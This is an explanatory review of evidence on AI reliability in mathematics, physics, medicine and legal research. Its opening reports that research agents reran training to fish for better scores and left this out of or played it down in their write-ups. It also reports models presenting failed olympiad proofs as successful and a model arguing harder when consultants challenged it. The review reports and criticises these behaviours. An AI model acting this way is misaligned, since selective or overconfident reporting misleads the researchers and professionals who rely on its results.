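The agents' own write-ups gave a better impression. When they stopped making progress, both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good. If a method only matches the baseline on average and its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. An honest report would give the average, or at least the number of runs.

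The traces show that both agents recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader could have confirmed every sentence without learning that the method was old, did almost nothing, or both.

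In the shadow evaluation, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results in their final papers. The agents dropped attractive claims that their results contradicted. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a numerical score, which they could inflate. The two evaluations also used different models.

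Owen and Bye then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results. Neither model fully matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when it had the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as finding a new one.

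### Olympiad proofs in 2025

A mathematical proof should be easier to judge, because an expert can check every step. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They began within hours of the problems' release and added some models later. Each model attempted each problem four times. Experienced olympiad competitors, two per problem, marked each proof out of seven.

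The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. People who fail an olympiad problem usually know they have failed, but the models almost always presented their failed attempts as successful. The only exceptions Petrov and colleagues mention are two attempts by OpenAI's o3.

Flawed logic was the most common fault. Some models called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. Others checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held for all numbers, the same mistake Nguyen found in the data-shift paper. Generalizing from small cases often gives the right answer when a problem asks only for a number.

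Language models graded the proofs much less reliably than the human graders, even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders gave them 0.9. These models are all now obsolete, but marking proofs is still hard to automate. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) returned to the same olympiad in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* and wrote that checking such proofs still relies mainly on experts.

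### Seven hundred open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems the site then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Aletheia checked its own solutions and put forward 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

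| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

All 200 had passed Aletheia's own check, so passing was weak evidence that a solution was correct. Of the 63 valid solutions, 50 (79%) answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, and a mathematician who checked only the logic would have approved them. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia, which had not received the site's definitions, used the wrong one.

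Only five of the 13 remaining solutions appeared to be new, and three of those solved just part of a problem. The other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. One was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The team had earlier counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched older papers, which took longer than checking the proofs. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself.

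These percentages are not Aletheia's success rate on open problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only located in the literature, and that the 700 include problems that were not really open. The first-round human graders also worked quickly and mostly outside their own specialties, so they may have made mistakes. Still, Feng and colleagues published the full counts, failures included, on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, and they warn that claims about AI speeding up science often count only the successes.

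### What a proof checker settles

AI produced far more important mathematics later in 2026, and software checked much of it. On 1 August, OpenAI released results from its then unreleased model Astra on ten open problems, all with certificates from the proof checker Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was made with AI. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines within a day and that several independently written checkers accepted it.

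In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The kernel rejects a gap however persuasive the surrounding text. A writer can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", but Lean reports this, so nobody should mistake the result for a finished proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* also describes its author's own failed proof, in which formalisation showed exactly where the argument stopped.

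The kernel therefore determines whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that such a difference is never negative. Someone who didn't know the convention could read this as a claim about ordinary arithmetic, where it is false.

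The same difficulty arose in real research with one of the Erdős problems. The problem is to find an infinite network that satisfies a condition on its finite parts and needs ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity) if linked points must have different colours. A stronger version also requires the network to have only ℵ₁ points, but one of Erdős's own papers left out this requirement, and the website copied the omission.

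Another Google model proved the version on the website by using a larger network. The proof contained an invalid step, which mathematicians repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis. A proof checker would have caught the invalid step but accepted the repaired proof, which still didn't answer the question Erdős had intended.

A mismatch between the formal statement and the usual one is much less of a worry with the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have studied its statement for over a century and many people can compare the two. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library, certified both the statement and the proof. An obscure problem or a newly defined concept gets less scrutiny. A checker also can't show whether a result is new or important, and Feng and colleagues found novelty the hardest thing to establish.

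### Errors in the experts' own answers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 problems with unpublished answers from experts across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most required known techniques in a new setting, such as repeating a published calculation in a different number of dimensions. To make marking simple, the researchers asked for numbers or sequences that an agent could not easily guess.

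| Agent | Right with web access (of 50) | Right without web access (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web access cost $116, or about $2.30 a problem. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the solutions after the experts corrected them.

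The researchers looked for mistakes where Astra and the experts disagreed, so they would have missed an expert's wrong answer if Astra had given the same one. This could have favoured Astra, but it probably made little difference, because two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. Other answer keys in the field have had similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

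The only problem Astra missed gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. No agent solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution plays on the terms of the question. Without web access, Astra also rejected as impossible two problems that it solved when it could go online.

The weaker agents sometimes made the same kind of error as models in the economics test, applying a true finding in a setting where it did not hold. In a problem about black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a paper on five dimensions without adapting them. Chandra and colleagues think an expert would have spotted some of these errors at once. Opus's errors were subtler. In one problem, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the different data given in the question.

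Each agent attempted the set only once in each condition, so small differences between scores mean little. The researchers also marked only the final answers, and *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a matching number does not prove that the argument behind it is sound. However, these numbers were hard to guess, so a completely unsound derivation would seldom have reached the right one.

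### Checkable answers, clear questions and stronger models

A reliable checker lets people benefit from a model that usually fails. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one valid proof in 60 attempts. A proof checker lets a mathematician ignore the failures, which would otherwise have to be separated by hand from about three valid proofs, even though all 60 attempts may look plausible. A model can therefore prove major theorems and still be unreliable on a single unchecked attempt.

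This works only if repeated attempts cannot produce a false pass, as reruns could with Epoch AI's score. Sixty attempts do not make Lean more likely to accept a false proof.

Outside mathematics, another language model often has to check the work, and such models have improved quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many known errors they detect in policy research papers, which AI can now write from start to finish. The first reasoning models caught about 30%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 99% in the part of the test where each paper had a single error. That figure doesn't count false alarms, and it covers only the kinds of error the researchers had defined. Errors also have to be corrected once they are found, and the agents in the shadow evaluation received good criticism but did little with it. Specialists' time remains scarce, and many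 scientists say their backlog of untested hypotheses is growing.

A checker cannot explain the physics results, however. The agents had no answer key or proof checker while they worked, though they could test their calculations numerically. But the agents' questions were precise. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist must first construct a theory, choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation, and that the problems in their study began after these steps. *First Proof* (2026), which tests AI on mathematicians' unpublished research problems, likewise describes its questions as belonging to the "final and most well-specified stage" of research. In the shadow evaluation, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when they had enough of it, and they got those decisions wrong.

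Performance depends on the strength of the model as well as the clarity of the question. In 2025, most models scored below 5% on clearly stated olympiad problems. The five agents in the physics test all used models from 2026 and had the same questions, but their scores with web access ranged from 21 to 49.

Stronger models also do better when part of the set-up is misleading. In a newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent had to measure the thermal properties of an unknown material with a simulator's help. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics and the agent was not told, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found large differences between models in how they chose experiments and interpreted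 noisy results in a machine-learning task, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

The evidence that the best current models are reliable, even without a checker, is strongest for precisely stated technical problems and much weaker for open-ended research. The agents that failed the shadow evaluation used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are older than Astra. Astra attempted Epoch AI's task, but it already knew the human method, so its score shows little about whether it could have invented a method itself. To separate the effect of the model from that of the question, researchers would need to give models like Astra open-ended questions whose answers they have not seen. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

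## Trials with professionals who receive wrong advice

The specialists who judged AI research and proofs knew their job was to find mistakes. A professional who asks a model for help has another job to do, such as treating a patient, and may spend only a few minutes on the reply. To measure how often people catch errors in that situation, researchers randomly choose who gets wrong advice and compare the decisions that follow.

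Automation bias, first described in aviation, means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. An accountant who passed on the agent's advice about Anna's condo without adding the missing deadline would commit an error of omission. Most trials measure only errors of commission.

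Wrong advice can greatly reduce professionals' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists, with a suggested risk category for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the suggestions came without reasons, the experiment shows how much the radiologists trusted an AI's verdict but doesn't test how well they judge its reasoning.

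### Errors planted in half of the cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial conducted from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by trained doctors.

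Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Their rubric covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Plain difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
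| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model that accounts for other influences on the scores. Suppose, hypothetically, that the group with the planted errors happened to include more senior doctors and would have scored 2.4 points higher than the other group on the same advice. The unadjusted difference of 11.6 points would then understate the harm, and the adjusted difference would be 14.0. Chance imbalances like this are common in groups of only 22 people, but the loss is substantial with or without the adjustment.

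The averages also understate the effect of the wrong advice, because half of the advice given to the second group was unaltered. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, first-choice accuracy on those cases was about 62% (the average of 62% and 90.5% is roughly 76%). According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so accuracy was probably lower than 62% among those who read the wrong advice.

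Both groups received AI advice, so the trial compared flawed advice with better advice and can't show whether doctors would do better without AI. Other experiments have included a condition without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than with no advice.

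An error rate of 50% is also far higher than a doctor would see with a current model, which could bias the result in either direction. Doctors may become suspicious after noticing one bad recommendation, and may stop checking after seeing hundreds of good ones. The planted errors may also have been easier or harder to notice than the errors a model makes on its own.

### Is the problem specific to AI?

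In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor would also do worse after reading a mistaken referral letter or an outdated textbook. If so, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what the trial measured.

The trial can't resolve this objection because all the wrong information came from ChatGPT. To resolve it, researchers would need to give different doctors an identically worded wrong recommendation, randomly attributed to an AI model, a senior colleague or a reference work. Another group would get no recommendation, and further groups would get the correct one, attributed to one of the same three sources.

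Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors in such a trial scored 75% with no recommendation, 63% with a wrong one attributed to a colleague, and 56% with the same one attributed to AI. The wrong information would account for a loss of 12 points, and the belief that it came from AI for another 7. If the last two scores were equal, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

Patients would be no safer if doctors were equally credulous about everything they read, not only about AI. A model can advise a doctor on every case, all day, which no colleague or textbook does, so the same tendency to accept wrong information could cause more harm. But the remedy would be different, because training about the weaknesses of AI would not address that general tendency.

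### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

When a doctor and an AI model give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have followed the model, or the same symptoms may have misled both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial designed in a way that can separate the two explanations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all based on difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the doctors saw them in only about half of the consultations, chosen at random.

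When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put a matching diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. So roughly 70% of these matches would have happened anyway, and seeing the suggestion accounts for at most the difference of 17 percentage points. Even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), since the trial was small. Earlier experiments had found that models make many of the same logical errors as people. In this trial, doctors often made the same errors as the assistant without seeing its suggestions, which suggests that a doctor's own judgement is a weak check on the hardest cases.

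The assistant also helped doctors find the right diagnosis, which was among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. This gain probably overstates the benefit in ordinary practice, because the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Whether an explanation helps

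*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated reasons help professionals spot its mistakes. The study involved 101 US radiologists and 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format, with GPT-4's own mistakes left in.

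The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's. A range means the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

| Format of the advice | Model's first diagnosis right | Radiologists matched a right diagnosis | Radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
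| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning group had the best results, but the last two columns don't support that explanation very well. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Their advantage over that group came mostly from accepting right diagnoses more often and from receiving slightly better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases in which the format made the most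 difference.

The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered little. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists in the reasoning group accepted it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was also right and 94.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong. They apparently judged the diagnosis against the scan and their own knowledge. This protects them from some plausible but wrong answers, but it also means they will usually miss flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

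The list of five diagnoses had the worst results, although it contained the correct one in 80% of cases. Lists are standard practice in medicine, and the rare-disease cases in *CLExEval* suggested that a model's list would often be more useful than its final answer. But the radiologists usually took the first item. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete and discourage people from thinking of others. The exact percentages for wrong advice are unreliable because the reasoning format was wrong on only four of the 20 cases and the list on seven.

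In an older experiment, explanations also did little to protect clinicians from biased image-reading software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were 61.7% accurate with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% accurate when explanations were added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Doctors can to some extent tell a strong model from a weak one by reading its work. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to score and rank analyses of nine cases, some written by models and others by human doctors, without relying on the models' test results. The researchers used the ratings to estimate how capable each model appeared. Models with higher scores on medical benchmarks appeared more capable, but each further gain in score made less difference. One possible reason is that once analyses are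 good enough, readers can no longer tell them apart. Another is that the benchmarks reward things that matter little to a practising doctor. In either case, a favourable impression of a model is a poor guide to whether its next answer is right.

### Warnings built from other models

In a follow-up trial posted in June, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second opinion helps when reading the advice carefully is not enough. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases.

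One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The physicians received the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The gain of 7.6 points also doesn't mean that the warnings repair half of the earlier 14-point loss, because the two trials made different comparisons with different doctors and a different model.

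A bigger uncertainty is whether the traffic light would work on a model's own mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors in this trial, so other models had no reason to share them. Models' own errors often have a common cause. In the test by Ismail and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Gemini all ruled out the same blood-pressure drug for the pregnant patient with asthma. Three models that made the same mistake would give it a green light, and the doctor would have more reason to trust it. To test this, researchers could repeat the trial with a model's own wrong answers.

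### Who goes first

The order of work also affects how doctors use advice. An early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave physicians access to GPT-4 but no particular procedure for using it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Many doctors evidently didn't benefit from advice that was better than their own answers.

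Some of the same researchers then built a system that required the clinician and the model to analyse each case separately. It compared the two analyses, listed their disagreements and critiqued both. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the system with 70 clinicians on the same cases as the earlier trial. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's analysis. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI.

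Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to the new procedure. That may be right, but they didn't randomly assign doctors to the old and new procedures. The doctors in the second trial may have done better because they were more used to working with AI.

One group in the trial answered each case twice, before and after seeing the model's analysis, so the results also show how often advice did harm when no errors had been planted. Everett and colleagues compared the two scores for the final diagnosis and next steps. The score rose in 52 cases (about 35%), fell in 12 (about 8%) and stayed the same in 83. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case, which the trial did not measure separately.

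The model's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly separate analysis in 48% of a sample of 29 of these cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the model answered first. Doctors who had already read the model's list may have deliberately added different possibilities, which would explain part of the gap. But the result is a good reason to ask a model for its view before revealing your own, since agreement is weak evidence if the model has copied the answer. Nearly all participants reported that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence.

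### Consultants who questioned the model

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

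Like the planted errors in the medical trials, this task was selected to expose a weakness, so the 19 points do not measure how much AI harms consulting work in general. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and newer models would probably solve the problem. The experiment remains important because it compared people who had the model with people who did not, and the consultants who lost accuracy would have done better without it.

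In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues found that when consultants questioned the model, an obvious remedy for wrong advice, the model often responded with more persuasion. A consultant who challenged a claim could receive a longer and better-organised argument for the same conclusion.

This is the reverse of the sycophancy that Ping and colleagues measured. Defending an answer is correct when the answer is right, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell a justified defence from an unjustified one, so asking the model "Are you sure?" provides little evidence. Checking a figure in the original document, or giving the problem to a new session without the first answer, is a better test. The conversations also don't show how much the extra persuasion worsened the consultants' final answers. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the final answers of consultants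 randomly told to challenge the model, check the documents or do neither.

### How well doctors do without AI

A professional's check is less useful when the professional would probably get the case wrong. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also describes. The system coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. It decides what to ask the patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

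| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the simulation worked. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model with the full case file released a finding only if the doctor or the AI asked for it. If they ordered a test that was not in the published case, the model made up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have revealed that the test did not lead toward the diagnosis. Another model scored the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more, meaning that any error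 would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged, counted as correct. On a sample of the AI's diagnoses, the grader agreed well with physicians (kappa 0.70), and in most disagreements it was too strict.

The complex cases are a hard test for a general physician. The journal publishes them partly because they are puzzling, and in a hospital the physician would call in specialists. Microsoft compared its system with individual doctors, not with specialist teams. The simulation also does not show whether patients would recover sooner. Microsoft is planning a prospective study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' assessments.

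A study from April, covered in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026), adds to the evidence that models can outperform doctors on emergency cases. The model worked only from text, while doctors in an emergency department can also see and hear the patient.

A doctor who would solve only 36% of such cases can't reliably check the system by working out the diagnosis independently. Reviewing an answer is often easier than finding one, so the doctor might still notice that a proposed disease doesn't fit the blood tests. Microsoft's study measured how often the system and the doctors were right separately, but not how many of the system's errors a doctor would catch.

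### Errors that remain after review

The value of review depends on two rates: how often the reviewer catches a wrong answer and how often the reviewer overrules a right one. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch and correct 60% of its errors. These are invented figures. Of 1,000 answers, 100 would be wrong at first and 40 would still be wrong after review, or 4% of the total. That is the best case, because it assumes that reviewers never replace a right answer with a wrong one. In general,

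final error rate = (model's error rate × share of errors missed) + (model's accuracy × share of right answers overruled)

| Right answers wrongly overruled (hypothetical) | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 8.5% |
| 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 13.0% |

If reviewers overrule about one right answer in 15, the review has no net benefit. This threshold falls as models improve. With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the same reviewers would do more harm than good if they overruled more than about 1.2% of its right answers.

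The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who catches an error knows the right answer. The radiology trial suggests that this is often untrue. Of every 100 diagnoses the model gave with step-by-step reasoning, 20 were wrong, and the radiologists rejected about 14 of those. They also rejected between five and seven of the 80 right ones. Spitzer and colleagues found that the model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the radiologists must have replaced at most about half of the 14 with the correct diagnosis. If they had corrected most of them, they would have been more accurate than the model.

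A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one can still help the patient by ordering another test or asking a specialist. Most of these trials required a diagnosis at the end of each case, so their scores give little credit for rejecting a wrong one. They also tend to report one average score, which combines the errors doctors caught with the right answers they overruled. A warning system like the traffic light could raise that average while making doctors distrust sound advice, and this would be visible only if the trials reported separate figures for cases with right and wrong advice.

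## Products in use: tests, incidents and surveys

In the trials, researchers knew which advice was wrong because they had planted the errors or already had the right answers. A law firm that buys an AI product has no answer key to check its output against. Evidence about errors in everyday use comes from outside tests, incidents that became public, and users' accounts.

### A test of legal research tools

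In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three products sold to lawyers: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The vendors had advertised this as a way to stop models from inventing cases, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

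The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not select questions that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was right and cited sources that supported it, incomplete if it declined to answer or cited nothing for its main points, and hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Another grader marked 48 of the answers independently, and agreement between the graders, measured by kappa, was 0.77.

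| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI had a low error rate mainly because it often failed to give a full answer. The tool searched only the vendor's own articles on legal practice, not case law.

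"Hallucinated" covers more than invented sources here. Nearly all of the 20 examples that Magesh and colleagues print involve real cases, statutes or articles that the tool misdescribed or misapplied. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) misreports the figures as fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses.

### Real cases that say the opposite

Four of the ten Westlaw examples state the reverse of what the court decided. In one, the tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The court had held that receiving the collateral does not count as recovering the money. The case was about how much a convicted borrower must repay, so the error could change what a client owes.

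In two of the others, the tool presented a trial court's ruling as the law, although the appeal judgment it cited had reversed that ruling. Appeal judgments usually set out the lower court's reasoning and the losing side's arguments before rejecting them, so they contain many sentences that state the wrong answer. In another example, about the online game *Second Life*, Westlaw's tool presented the defendant's position as the court's own, when the court was only reporting it. A lawyer who followed the link would find a real case on the right subject and would have to read on to discover the mistake.

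Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each tool had retrieved with the answer it wrote. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Since Westlaw hallucinated in 33% of its answers and Lexis+ AI in 17%, reasoning errors contributed to hallucinations in about 20% and 5% of all their answers, respectively. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's, so better retrieval would have left most of Westlaw's hallucinations in place. The vendors do not reveal how their products work, so the researchers had to infer these causes.

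Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to overruled cases but kept the sentences that relied on them. If so, this safeguard may have made errors harder to find, because readers had no link to follow for the claims most likely to be false.

### Tests of newer products

These error rates are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test and another product, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower error rate, but LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) relays the complaint that neither vendor had published its data. Even in 2024 the rates did not reflect ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult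 questions.

An October 2025 test by the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), the legal products were 78–81% accurate and ChatGPT, with web search, was 80% accurate, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI.

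Vals AI also scored whether valid legal sources supported each answer, separately from whether the answer was right (Scott, 2025, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*). That would expose a right answer with a bad citation. The products dated from July 2025, so this test is becoming outdated too.

LLRX also describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as students without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but made more of these errors. Retrieval seems to have helped, though a comparison of two products can't isolate its effect.

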